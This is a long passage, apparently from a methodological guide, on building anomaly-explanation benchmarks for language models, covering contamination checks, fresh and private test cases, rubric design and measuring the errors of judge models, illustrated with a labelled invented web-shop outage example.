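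Dates are better evidence that a model has not seen the test answers. *TRAIL* (2026) notes that the templates of the test collection Loghub-2.0 were released in August 2023, while the training data of one of its models, Llama-3-8B, end in March 2023. That model is therefore unlikely to have trained on those templates. It may still have trained on the logs themselves, and hand-made templates for smaller samples of the same logs had been public since 2019. *VarParser* uses dates less carefully. It states that its version of GPT-3.5 was no longer being updated when Loghub-2.0 appeared, but the 0125 in the version's name stands for January 2024. The training data may well end earlier, but *VarParser* would have to give that date to support its argument.

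*TRAIL* also argues that leakage would help all the parsers in its comparison equally, since they use the same models. This argument is reasonable for comparing parsers, unless one parser's prompts are better at getting the model to recall leaked data. It doesn't work for comparing models, which is the purpose of most anomaly benchmarks.

### Changing the case and comparing scores

Memory should stop helping a model once the case no longer matches what the model remembers. Bordt and colleagues tested this by changing digits that didn't matter, altering names and other identifiers, rewording column headings and rounding numbers in their tables. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points on average across five memorised tables, but the same changes made no real difference on new tables. The largest drop was on the Titanic list, from 96% to 82% once the names and some digits had changed,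 probably because the model could no longer recall who had survived.

The new tables are essential to this test, because a change can make a task harder even for a model that hasn't memorised the data. When Bordt and colleagues replaced the headings with X1, X2 and so on and rescaled the numbers, GPT-4 fell from 78% to 57% on a new table of incomes. There was no sign that it had memorised this table, so the loss came from removing useful information. The agent that Bendinelli and colleagues tested similarly lost 32 points on freshly simulated data.

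For the web shop, suppose a builder has 100 published cases and makes 100 new ones on the same test copy of the site, with the same mix of faults. The builder then produces three variants of every case.

- Rename the services. "Payment" becomes "billing" in every log, trace and question. A meaningless name such as "svc-07" would make the case harder.
- Move the drop. The outage now begins on Thursday at 15:20 instead of Tuesday at 14:00, and all timestamps shift with it. The new time has to be another weekday afternoon, so that 600 orders are still abnormal.
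- Change the cause. The builder runs the test copy again with a valid certificate and a full disk on the payment service. Editing the old log by hand is riskier, since a forgotten certificate error in the checkout log would leave the case with two causes.

A model might then score as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | 100 published cases | 100 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 64 |
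| Services renamed | 67 | 62 |
| Drop moved | 71 | 63 |
| Cause changed | 45 | 60 |

Renaming lowers scores by 6 points on the published cases and 2 on the new ones. The new cases can't have been in the training data, so their 2-point loss measures how much harder renaming makes the task. The other 4 points lost on the published cases may come from the model no longer recalling them, but with only 100 cases, a difference of 4 points could also be chance. Moving the anomalous drop has almost no effect on scores.

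Changing the cause lowers the score by 28 points on the published cases but only 4 on the new ones. This 24-point difference is much larger because a model that recognises the old outage and answers "expired certificate" is now wrong. If 27 of the 55 wrong answers on the changed published cases name the old cause, but only 2 of the 40 on the changed new cases do, that confirms the model is reciting answers from memory.

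The model answers an estimated 24 of the 100 published cases from memory, but it would have solved about 64% of those anyway. Memory therefore inflates the original score by only about 9 points (roughly 24 × 0.36), which matches the gap between 73 and 64.

This calculation is valid only if the new cases are as difficult as the published ones. If the published cases are real outages and the new ones come from fault injection, the 9-point gap could have other causes. The wrong answers are then better evidence of contamination, because nothing in the data points to an expired certificate when the certificate is valid and the disk is full. A builder should still check how often the model names certificates in other cases, since it may do so often regardless of the data.

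### Preventing contamination

The most direct protection is to keep the test private. Registration alone may help, as it perhaps did for the credit data. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) mention an experiment in which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% when researchers replaced a well-known school mathematics test with a new, unpublished version.

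A private test allows good comparisons over time, because the cases stay the same. But outsiders can't check the labels, look for shortcuts or repeat the test, so they have to trust whoever runs it. The test also becomes less private with use, because the benchmark's builder has to send the cases to the company that owns each commercial model tested. The builder needs an agreement that the company won't train on them.

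Fresh cases don't rely on secrecy. The builder collects outages that happened after the training cutoffs of all the models being compared, or produces new ones by fault injection, and replaces them when newer models arrive. Writing good cases is expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 448 questions of the science test GPQA cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each.

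An even bigger drawback is that scores from different sets of cases are hard to compare. If one model scored 70% on the spring cases and its successor scores 74% on the autumn cases, the autumn cases may just have been easier. To compare the two models, the builder has to run the older one on the autumn cases too, which is impossible if its provider has withdrawn it.

Generated cases take less work to produce, because a program like the one Lan and colleagues used for AXIS can plant new anomalies in new series every time it runs. Scores stay comparable if the program stays the same and each test has enough cases to even out differences in difficulty. But developers can use the same program to produce training data. A model could then learn the program's patterns, such as the few types of anomaly it plants, without ever being trained on a test case.

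TimeSeriesExamAgent uses language-model agents to generate questions about existing time-series datasets, which makes it easier to produce tests for specialised fields such as medicine. The risk of contamination depends on which data the agents receive. If they write a new question about an old public heart recording, the model being tested may have been trained on the recording and its diagnosis. With a hospital's unpublished recordings, both the question and the data would be new. Two sets of generated questions are comparable only if somebody has shown that they are equally difficult. Each set also needs the same checks of labels and solvability as cases written by people.

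Rewriting old cases is the cheapest option, and there is good evidence that it works poorly. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of rewriting questions on five benchmarks and ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They first checked with three detection methods that the models weren't already contaminated. They then contaminated the models on purpose by training them on the original questions, and judged each rewriting method by two measures:

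- Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting.
- Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after it has trained on the originals.

Both measures compare results question by question, because equal totals can mislead. A model that solves questions 1 and 2 of the original and questions 4 and 5 of the new version gets the same score on both, even though the new version may test something different. The table gives some results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after mild contamination.

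| Version of the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Six kinds of edit combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New questions that test recall of basic facts and ideas | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Replacing words with synonyms gave hardly any protection against contamination. Heavier edits helped a little more, but they changed the result on nearly a third of the questions even for an uncontaminated model. Only new questions gave strong protection, and they amounted to a different test. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning was significantly more resistant to contamination on every benchmark than the unedited questions were. Some edits also made the original answer wrong, as when one method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States.

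Resistance doesn't measure memory alone, since training on 1,000 science questions may also teach a model some science, which would lower the resistance of even a perfect rewriting. But that can't explain why synonyms did so little, and renaming the shop's services would probably do little to decontaminate a benchmark too. Changing the cause protects much better, but it creates a new case, so scores on it aren't comparable with scores on the old one.

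Al-Lawati and colleagues argue for publishing benchmarks in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. When a language model reads a question, it computes lists of numbers for each token and stores some of them to use when writing its answer. The researchers would publish these stored numbers instead of the question's text, because a model can answer from them alone but training requires the tokens. Since each model computes different numbers, they suggest using one widely adopted model as a reference and translating its numbers for the others.

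This proposal fits explanations badly. It would leave the expected answers in plain text on the grounds that an answer is useless without its question, which may be true only of short answers like "B" or "42". A reference explanation such as "The payment service's certificate expired at 14:00, so checkout could not connect" contains most of the case, and a model trained on it could recall it when given the order counts. Engineers also couldn't read the published cases to check them, apart from a sample in plain text. Scores would depend partly on how well the translation worked for each model, so two equally skilled models might score differently.

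For most builders, a mixture of public and private cases is more practical. They can publish a few dozen cases so that others can inspect the format and labels, keep the rest private, and add a fresh batch every six months. To compare the batches, they can run the same fixed model on both. If it scores 64% on the old batch and 58% on the new one, the new batch is about 6 points harder, and they can allow for this when comparing other models. The fixed model's training data must end before either batch became public. Otherwise it may have been trained on some of the old cases, which would make the new batch look harder than it is.

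## Choosing how to grade a written explanation

Once the cases are sound and new to the models, the builder has to score each explanation. The strictest method lets a model answer only with one letter from a list of options. The loosest lets it write freely, and a judge model assesses the text against criteria from experts. To compare the methods, suppose the web shop's reference explanation is "Orders fell by 40% at 14:00 because checkout could not connect to the payment service, whose certificate had expired." Four models answer as follows.

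| Name | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Correct | Orders fell by 40% at 14:00 because the certificate of the payment service had expired and checkout could not connect. |
| Wrong percentage | Orders fell by 60% at 14:00 because checkout could not connect to the payment service, whose certificate had expired. |
| Wrong cause | Orders fell by 40% at 14:00 because checkout could not connect to the payment service, whose domain had expired. |
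| Reworded | Sales dropped two fifths from 2 pm: pay-svc presented a lapsed security cert and the till program rejected it. |

The wrong percentage is an easy mistake to make, because orders fell *to* 60% of their usual level. The wrong cause is more serious, because an engineer who believed it would renew the registration of the service's web address, and checkout would still fail to connect. The reworded explanation is fully correct, since "pay-svc" is the payment service's name in the logs.

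### Multiple choice

A multiple-choice question about the outage might list four possible causes: an expired certificate, an expired domain, a full disk and an overloaded server. Three of the four models would choose the certificate, and nobody would learn that one of them got the size of the drop wrong.

*MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this format to test models as factory inspectors. The benchmark has 39,672 questions about 8,366 photographs of products such as cables and screws. GPT-4V was given each photograph with the defect marked in red, along with a similar flawless product for comparison. It described the photograph, then wrote the questions, the answers and the wrong options. A team of 26 people filtered out bad questions in a little over 200 hours, or about 18 seconds per question. The researchers shuffled the options because language models can favour certain positions.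 If a model didn't answer with a letter, a program picked the option closest to its text. The program can pick the wrong option, for example by matching "this is not a scratch" to "scratch".

The table shows some of the results, as percentages of correct answers.

| Question | Chance | GPT-4o | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defect? | 50 | 69 | 95 |
| Where is it? | 25 | 56 | 92 |
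| What type is it? | 25 | 66 | 75 |
| What effect could it have? | 25 | 83 | 94 |
| Average of all seven kinds of question | 29 | 75 | 87 |

GPT-4o was much better at identifying a defect's effects than at noticing or locating the defect, probably in part because the questions were multiple choice. A question about a defect's effects reveals that there is a defect, and general knowledge is often enough to tell a sensible consequence from a silly one. Multiple-choice tests typically err in this way, by giving credit for recognising an answer that the model might not have produced. The average score also overstates GPT-4o's skill with anomalies because it includes two kinds of question about the product itself, on which the model scored 95% and 83%.

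Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) object to multiple-choice questions in *RobustMAD* because real inspectors ask open questions and get no list of possible answers. Their benchmark has 4,510 multiple-choice and 7,380 open questions about 410 images from two of the datasets that MMAD draws on. Some models rank differently on the two formats. GPT-5 Nano beat the smaller MiniCPM-V 4.0 on multiple choice (82% to 77%) but lost to it on the open questions (an average of 2.73 out of 5 to 2.89).

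The reversal doesn't prove that the list of options had helped GPT-5 Nano, because the open questions were different ones and the marks also reflected completeness and style. Another comparison by Arunan and colleagues is weak for the same reason. One model answered 98% of multiple-choice questions about objects correctly but averaged less than 4 out of 5 on open ones, which they call a performance gap. A percentage of right answers and a mark for quality are on different scales, so part of that gap may come from strict marking.

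Multiple choice is still a good way to test, with little effort, one narrow skill, such as telling an expired certificate from an expired domain, if an engineer would seriously consider the wrong options.

### Fields that code can check

A form with blank fields removes the hints. The model enters when the fault began, which component it began in, and what caused it. A program then compares each entry with the reference label.

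OpenRCA grades an answer by comparing its fields with labels. As Gopal and Krishnan describe its rules, a start time counts as correct if it is within 60 seconds of the label. OpenRCA has both an all-or-nothing score and a partial score that gives credit for each correct field. A time window can contain two faults, and an answer that lists the wrong number of faults scores zero. A model that found an expired certificate but also reported a fault that never happened would therefore score no better than one that found nothing. Gopal and Krishnan avoid this problem by telling their own system how many faults to look for, which an engineer in a real outage wouldn't know.

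Grading code gives the same answer the same grade every time, and anyone can check it. It typically errs by rejecting a right answer for a trivial reason. Suppose the certificate expires at 14:00, but checkout keeps old connections open for two more minutes, so the first failed call is at 14:02. A model that reports 14:02 has read the call trace correctly, but it fails if the code allows an error of only 60 seconds. The builder should check how precisely the data can establish the time before setting the tolerance.

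Names cause a similar problem. The reworded explanation contains neither "payment service" nor "expired certificate", so a program that looks for those words would reject both entries. Gopal and Krishnan use a language model to translate answers into the allowed names before scoring. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of automated fault diagnosis, the judge model must accept any listed alias of the faulty component, but it must not assume that two names match just because they occupy the same place in the chain of failures.

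Translating a model's written answer into one of the allowed causes is already part of the grading. If this step turns the vague answer "connection problem" into "expired certificate" because that is the nearest allowed cause, the model gets full marks for something it never wrote. A human-checked list of aliases is safer, and "connection problem" should stay untranslated.

### Similarity to a reference text

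Free text doesn't fit into fields, so many researchers measure how closely it resembles the reference explanation. Yang and colleagues use four such measures for RATs40K. They name them without giving formulas, but the usual definitions are these:

- **Embedding cosine.** A language model, in this case one called ELECTRA, turns each text into a list of numbers. For lists u and v, the score is u·v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction.
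- **TF-IDF similarity.** Each text becomes a list of word weights. A word's weight is the number of times it occurs in the text, multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Common words therefore count for little. The score is again the cosine of the two lists.
- **Edit-distance (Levenshtein) similarity.** Let d be the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, and L the length of the longer text. The score is 1 − d/L.
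- **Token-sequence similarity.** If the texts share M words in the same order and have T words in total, the score is 2M/T.

The explanation with the wrong cause has 19 words, as does the reference, and they differ only in "domain" and "certificate". If we count edits in whole words instead of characters, the edit-distance similarity is

1 − 1/19 = 0.95

The token-sequence similarity is 2 × 18/38, which is also 0.95. The cosine is the same if every word has equal weight, because 18 of the 19 words match. The same calculations give the following scores for all four explanations.

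| Measure | Correct | Wrong percentage | Wrong cause | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance, in words | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Token sequence | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cosine of word counts | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Both wrong explanations score higher than both right ones on all three measures. One right explanation loses points for putting the certificate before the connection, and the other is reworded so that it shares only the word "the" with the reference.

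Giving more weight to rare words helps a little. If "certificate" and "domain" each had three times the weight of any other word, the cosine for the explanation with the wrong cause would fall to 18/27 = 0.67, and the correct explanation would score 0.91. But the one with the wrong percentage would still score highest, at 0.96, and the reworded explanation would stay near zero.

Embeddings should handle rewording better, because texts with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers. Their weakness is that texts on the same subject also get similar numbers. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, every model had an average embedding cosine between 0.88 and 0.96. A version of Qwen2.5 that was given only charts of the data scored 0.93, although it almost never identified the type of anomaly correctly (F1 of 0.007). GPT-4 did detect a problem when it rated the logic of each explanation from 1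 to 5, giving that model the lowest average, 1.58.

The edit-distance scores in the same tests were equally uninformative, all falling between 0.16 and 0.28. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* argues more generally that similarity to a reference can hide a partly wrong diagnosis.

Researchers who used similarity scores sometimes read the answers as well. In *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024), two of the authors sorted 300 diagnoses by hand. They separated precise answers from correct ones that left out specifics and correct ones that added false details. Among the answers that missed the cause, they separated those that admitted a lack of evidence from confident mistakes. Similarity scores show none of these differences, all of which would matter to an engineer.

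### A judge model that sees the reference

A judge model can read for meaning. In the simplest version, it receives the explanation and the reference and decides whether they agree.

*LADBench* (Kondapalli, Radovanovic and colleagues, 2026) tests models on more than 1,000 generated pictures of things that make no sense, such as a mailbox in the middle of a road. A small model, GPT-5 nano, compares each answer with a reference label and returns one word. The label is the instruction that produced the picture, sometimes slightly edited. The tested model first gets the picture alone. If it misses the anomaly, it gets a second try after being told that something is wrong, and then a third with a hint about the category. Success on the first, second or third try earns 100%, 67% or 33% of a point, respectively.

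People checked about a tenth of the answers. The researchers then applied the grader's error rates for each model to all of that model's answers, and this changed which model ranked first.

| Model | Score from the grader | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 60.9% |

Kondapalli and colleagues still compare the models by the uncorrected scores, although the grader was apparently too harsh on Gemini 3 Flash and too lenient with GPT-5 mini. The grader's one-word verdicts don't show why. Some of the harsh grades may be due to accidental flaws, which are common in generated pictures. A model that reports one of these flaws instead of the mailbox has found a real anomaly, but its answer doesn't match the label.

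A judge model can also report what kind of mistake it found. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SmartHome-Bench*, collected 1,203 videos from home cameras, with a written description of each and the reasons why it was normal or abnormal. They first read models' output for 100 videos and found five types of failure. Then they had GPT-4 compare all the output with the human texts and choose from a list of coded options:

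- A: the text matches the reference
- B: it misinterprets an event
- C: it leaves out something important
- D: it adds something that did not happen
- E: it misses the context, for example by taking the homeowner for a stranger
- F: the model produced no text
- G: another error
- H: there is no reference text.

GPT-4 could assign several error codes at once. These codes are more useful than a score because a developer would deal with missing details differently from invented ones. Zhao and colleagues found, for instance, that missing context was more common in the models' reasoning than in their descriptions, and they suggest supplying more context by letting the system recognise familiar faces.

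GPT-4 received only the two texts, not the video. Option D concerns whether an event is absent from the video, but GPT-4 could tell only whether it was absent from the human description, which was limited to 200 words. If a model correctly mentioned a cat by the door and the annotator hadn't, GPT-4 might well count the cat as an invention. A judge that sees only the reference is prone to this error, and it gets worse as the tested models become more observant than the annotators.

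### A judge model that also sees the data

The obvious remedy is to give the judge the data. For the open questions in RobustMAD, GPT-5 receives the image, the question, the model's answer, a human-checked reference answer, and examples of human grading. It gives separate marks from 1 to 5 for technical accuracy, comprehensiveness, relevance, and style and clarity, plus an overall mark that drops sharply when accuracy or comprehensiveness is low. The separate marks showed that the small models lost far more points on accuracy and comprehensiveness than on style.

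Arunan and colleagues put much more work into their reference answers than multiple choice requires. Twelve people spent about 560 hours reviewing the questions and answers, or nearly three minutes on each. Five others graded a random 5% of the open-ended answers, and GPT-5's grades matched theirs in 93.8% of cases. Most of these five were machine-learning researchers, so the figure doesn't show that factory inspectors would agree with GPT-5's grades.

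One of their rules would be wrong for many anomaly benchmarks. If a question has no answer, for example because it asks about a part that isn't in the picture, a model that only points this out gets a low mark. To get a high mark, it must also guess what the user meant and offer useful information about the image. That may suit a factory assistant, but when the payment log is missing from the shop's data, "the cause cannot be determined" is the right answer, and a rubric shouldn't reward a model for adding more.

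Other benchmarks also use judge models. Lan and colleagues use Gemini 2.5. The judge in *TSQueryBench* (2026) checks numerical claims directly against the time series.

This method is difficult because the judge has to do part of the task itself. A judge model that can't find a certificate error in a payment log can't confirm that someone else found it, and an outage may come with gigabytes of telemetry. The builder can make the judge's work easier by supplying the relevant extracts, such as the order counts, the failed calls and the log lines about the certificate. But extracts that contain only the evidence for the reference explanation bring back the cat problem, so the judge also needs a way to look up the rest of the telemetry.

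### Criteria from experts

Sometimes the answer is known but there is no agreed explanation. A hospital knows afterwards which patients developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but nobody has written down the correct reasons for predicting each case. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks whether an explanation relies on the features that experts would use. The benchmark covers seven tasks, including predicting sepsis and classifying exploding stars.

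OpenAI's o3 surveyed the literature for each task and drafted a list of criteria with citations. One expert in the field then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones, and revised the list until it reflected what colleagues would accept. For sepsis, one criterion is an age over 65. GPT-4o grades each explanation in steps.

1. It splits the explanation into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own.
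2. It rejects claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. About 72% of claims pass.
3. It matches each remaining claim with the closest criterion and scores the match as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
4. It averages the scores of all claims, counting the rejected ones as 0.

In one example, a model calls a patient high-risk because the patient is 37 years old, has elevated glucose and low blood pressure, and seems distressed. Low blood pressure is a standard warning sign and would presumably score 1. Doctors give little weight to glucose and distress, so these would score 0. The age scores 0.5 because age is the right feature but 37 is the wrong value. The average is 1.5/4, or about 0.38.

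That half point is generous, since being 37 is a reason to expect *less* risk. Havaldar and colleagues give full marks to the claim that because a patient is 37, they are not at risk.

The researchers had pairs of doctoral students check a sample of GPT-4o's work. Its average accuracy was 94% for splitting texts into claims, 87% for rejecting claims and 92% for matching them with criteria. But the students' agreement with each other on the last two steps was only about 0.4 (kappa), perhaps partly because most judgments fell in one category.

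More basically, the average ignores omissions, so an explanation that makes one good claim and stops scores 1. The average also treats all claims as equally important. Suppose engineers write criteria for the web shop that cover the size of the drop, when it started, the failed connection and the fault behind it. The correct and reworded explanations would each score 1, a great improvement on text similarity. But the explanation with the wrong percentage and the one with the wrong cause would both score 0.75, because each gets one of the four claims wrong.

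### Writing a rubric for the shop

A rubric for an anomaly benchmark should therefore keep these claims apart. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) offers good advice on wording, although its rubric is for explanations in general. The rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, with definitions and examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. It also separates the parts an explanation must contain, such as a reason and evidence, from qualities such as grammar, conciseness and plausibility. This separation matters because models write fluently even when they are wrong.

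Their rubric couldn't grade the shop's explanations by itself. It measures whether evidence is plausible, and an expired domain is plausible even if it isn't the cause. In an anomaly benchmark, the cause is known, so graders can also check whether the explanation is true. For the web shop, the rubric could look like this.

| Criterion | Question | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Does the explanation name the payment service, and a start between 13:55 and 14:05? | Half for each |
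| Magnitude | Does it give the drop in orders as 38% to 42%? | 1 or 0 |
| Cause | Does it state that the certificate had expired? | 1 if it does, 0.5 if it is true but incomplete ("payment connections fail"), 0 if it is wrong |
| Evidence | Which of these does it cite: the drop in orders, the failed calls, the certificate error in the log? | One third for each |
| Unsupported claims | How many other statements lack support in the input? | A count, ideally 0 |

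A judge model can extract the service, the time and the percentage from the text, and code can compare them with the label. That way "two fifths" can count as 40% without leaving the arithmetic to the judge. For magnitude, the builder should also record the size of the error. Reported drops of 43% and 60% both fail the shop's criterion, but only the model that reports 60% has misread the data. *Time to Revisit Exact Match* (Abbood et al., 2025) found that a model answering numerical questions about time can be close on average even if it is rarely exactly right.

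Here are the results for the four explanations.

| Explanation | Location | Magnitude | Cause | Evidence | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Wrong percentage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Wrong cause | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Reworded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

The two right explanations now get the same scores, and each wrong one loses credit only where it is wrong. The last column counts only errors not already penalised, so the expired domain isn't counted twice. An explanation that identified the certificate but also claimed a database failure would have a 1 there. None of the four gets full credit for evidence, because none mentions the certificate error in the payment log. This criterion covers only the evidence an explanation cites, while Kwok and colleagues separately measure what a model inspected.

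Adding the scores up would hide much of the difference between these errors. If having no unsupported claims earns 1 point, the explanation with the wrong percentage and the one with the wrong cause both average 0.73 across the five criteria. Readers usually want one number, so the builder could count an explanation as passed only if the cause is right and there are no unsupported claims. The builder has to fix the rule before anyone sees the results, or they could pick one that favours a particular model.

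The question given to the model must also ask for everything the rubric grades. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues keep their rubric secret from whoever writes the explanations, which makes sense when the aim is to see what people and models write unprompted. But a model shouldn't lose a point for leaving out the size of the drop if nobody asked for it. The shop's question should ask for the time, component, size, cause and evidence, without hinting at the answers.

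Two engineers should separately grade the same 20 or 30 explanations before the builder relies on the rubric. Where they disagree, the rubric's wording is probably the cause. For example, one engineer might accept "authentication failure" as an incomplete cause while the other marks it wrong. The builder can then add that phrase to the rubric as an example.

### Crediting what the reference lacks

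Suppose a fifth model gives the right cause and adds that checkout retried every failed call five times, which slowed the site for customers paying by invoice. The reference doesn't mention retries. A judge that compares only the two texts may treat the retries as made up, even though they appear in the call trace.

The judge should therefore mark each claim as agreeing with the reference, contradicting it, or not covered by it. Only the claims that aren't covered need further work.

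1. Someone checks the claim against the full input, using code where possible and an engineer otherwise. The engineer shouldn't know which model made the claim.
2. If the input supports the claim, it doesn't count as unsupported. If it also helps to explain the anomaly, the builder adds it to the reference as an accepted alternative or an optional detail.
3. If the input doesn't support the claim, it counts as unsupported even if it happens to be true. A model might write that the renewal reminder went to a former colleague's inbox. This is what happened in the shop, but a model that has seen only logs and order counts must have guessed it.
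4. After any change to the reference, the builder grades every model's answer to that case again and gives the benchmark a new version number.

The same procedure works when the reference gives the wrong cause or another cause is equally defensible. Because either can happen, answers that contradict the reference are worth spot-checking, especially when several strong models contradict it in the same way.

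How much this changes the scores depends on how complete the references are. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in cloud systems, lists the evidence that a full investigation should collect. It also examines runs in which a model named the right cause without collecting all of that evidence. In 5% of these runs, the model had established the cause by a valid route missing from the list, and crediting those runs would have changed the average evidence score by less than 0.02. In 73%, the model had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source, so the low scores were mostly deserved.

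There are fairly few sensible ways to trace those faults from symptom to cause. Photographs of odd scenes, such as those in CAVE, allow many more valid explanations, so a builder should expect to add to the references often. A quick way to test whether the references are complete enough is to have an engineer check 50 claims that they don't cover, drawn from all the tested models. If only 2 are valid, the references are nearly complete, but if 20 are, models are losing marks for valid claims that the annotators missed, and the references need another round of work before anyone publishes a ranking.

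## Measuring the grader's errors and reporting the score

Suppose a judge model passes 210 of the 300 explanations that a model wrote about the shop's outages. The 70% score depends on the judge as well as the model. The true share of correct explanations may be lower if the judge accepts many wrong ones, or higher if it rejects many correct ones.

### Grading explanations with known errors

A builder can measure both kinds of error by giving the judge explanations whose correctness is already known. *TSQueryBench* does this for time series. Its researchers generated 500 series of 100 to 500 time steps, 50 for each of ten types of question, for example about a spike, a seasonal drop, or a change in the average or the volatility. A program then wrote three explanations of each series by fixed rules:

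- The correct one fills a template with the true values, such as a spike at step 35 and a rise of 451.51%.
- The partly correct one has the right place or pattern, but its numbers are off by up to 15%, so the rise becomes 470.4%.
- The incorrect one denies that anything happened, puts the event in the wrong place, or gets its kind or direction wrong.

Six models did three tasks with this material. In the scoring task, a model saw a series, a question and one explanation, and graded the explanation as correct, partly correct or incorrect. In the ranking task, it picked the best of three explanations. In the writing task, it explained the series itself, and a person graded the result on the same three levels. The table gives the percentage that each model got fully right. Its last column rescales the scoring results so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect judge gets 100.

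| Model | Writing | Ranking | Scoring | Scoring, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 38 | 84 | 72 | 58 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 | 67 | 67 | 51 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 30 | 74 | 56 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 | 56 | 47 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31 | 41 | 35 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 49 | 29 | −6 |

The researchers' figures don't fully support their conclusion that models judge explanations reliably, and much better than they write them. Guessing is right 33% of the time in the scoring task. Llama did worse than that, Claude 3 Haiku did hardly better, and even Qwen gave more than a quarter of the explanations the wrong grade. In the writing task, guessing rarely works because a model would have to get both the time step and the percentage right. After the correction for guessing, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama were better at writing than at scoring, and DeepSeek was only 4 points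 better at scoring.

Some of the writing scores may also be too low. On changes in the average, Qwen scored 88% and no other model scored above 8%. The researchers attribute this gap to how the models structured their answers. Only one person graded the written explanations, so nobody knows whether a second grader would have been as strict.

A bigger problem is that the judges may have recognised the incorrect explanations by their style. The program wrote them in long, hedged sentences, such as "A comprehensive review of the series suggests no statistically significant anomaly". A judge that relied on style to spot these and guessed between the other two grades would score 67% without looking at the series, which is exactly what Gemma 4 scored. Gemma 4 may well have checked the data, but the test doesn't show whether it did.

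By the standards of late 2026, all six models are small or old, and a current frontier model could be a far better judge, so a builder has to repeat the test with the judge that will do the grading. For the shop, an engineer could take 50 reference explanations and change one fact in each, such as the size of the drop or the cause, then add 50 correct rewordings. Each should come in a short, confident version and a long, hedged one, so that style doesn't indicate which explanations are correct. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, define a judge as a model together with its prompt. They tried 37 models with five types of prompt, mostly on safety questions, and found that the best prompt depended on the model. Anyone who rewrites the prompt should therefore test the judge again.

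The test should also include explanations written by real models, because their mistakes differ from those of a program. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) needed a judge to decide whether a model's explanation of a faulty text matched a person's. They first tried several candidate judges on 50 pairs of explanations that a person had already compared. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the person in 85% to 90% of cases, and a small open model agreed in 60%.

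Fifty pairs is a small sample, so a judge that agrees on 45 of them could have a true agreement rate anywhere from 79% to 96%. Claude then graded explanations of 297 faults and marked 66.3% of GPT-4o's and 68.7% of Qwen2.5 32B's as correct. With a judge that errs in one case out of ten, a gap of 2.4 points can't establish which model is better.

### Right answers with wrong or missing reasons

The errors in TSQueryBench concern the answer itself. Bad reasoning may be harder to notice when the answer is right. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer questions correctly but explain the answers wrongly. In a separate request, they then asked the same model whether the text gave a right answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning. Another test used explanations that left out a key step.

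On average, the models recognised wrong reasoning 79% of the time and incomplete reasoning 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o recognised all of its own wrong explanations, while GPT-5 recognised only 47% of its own.

These percentages mix skill at writing explanations with skill at judging them, because the study compares each model only with itself. GPT-5 may have written explanations that were still sound and then judged them correctly. The expected reply was always "yes", so a model that tends to agree scores well without reading closely, as Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge.

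The low figure for incomplete reasoning may have a simpler cause, which is that "incomplete" is hard to apply without a written description of what a complete explanation contains. The prompt's example asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and gives the reason that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this reason incomplete, but it rules out the other three options, so a judge could reasonably accept it.

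In the shop's benchmark, an explanation that names the certificate but cites only the fall in orders as evidence would be incomplete. A judge asked "Is this explanation correct?" may pass it. The builder should include some such explanations in the test set and check whether the judge deducts credit for the missing evidence, as the rubric requires.

### Length, family and confident wording

Judges may also respond to features unrelated to correctness. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite two studies from 2024 in which judge models systematically favoured their own texts or style.

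*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) has a different purpose, but it provides newer figures on whether judges favour models from their own family. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology and mathematics questions with known solutions. The Gemma judge rated Gemma 3 higher relative to Qwen than the Mistral judge did, as it would if it favoured its own family, but only by about 1 point in each subject, well within the margin of error. In biology, both judges underrated Gemma 3. These results cover only one pair of related models, so other families may behave differently.

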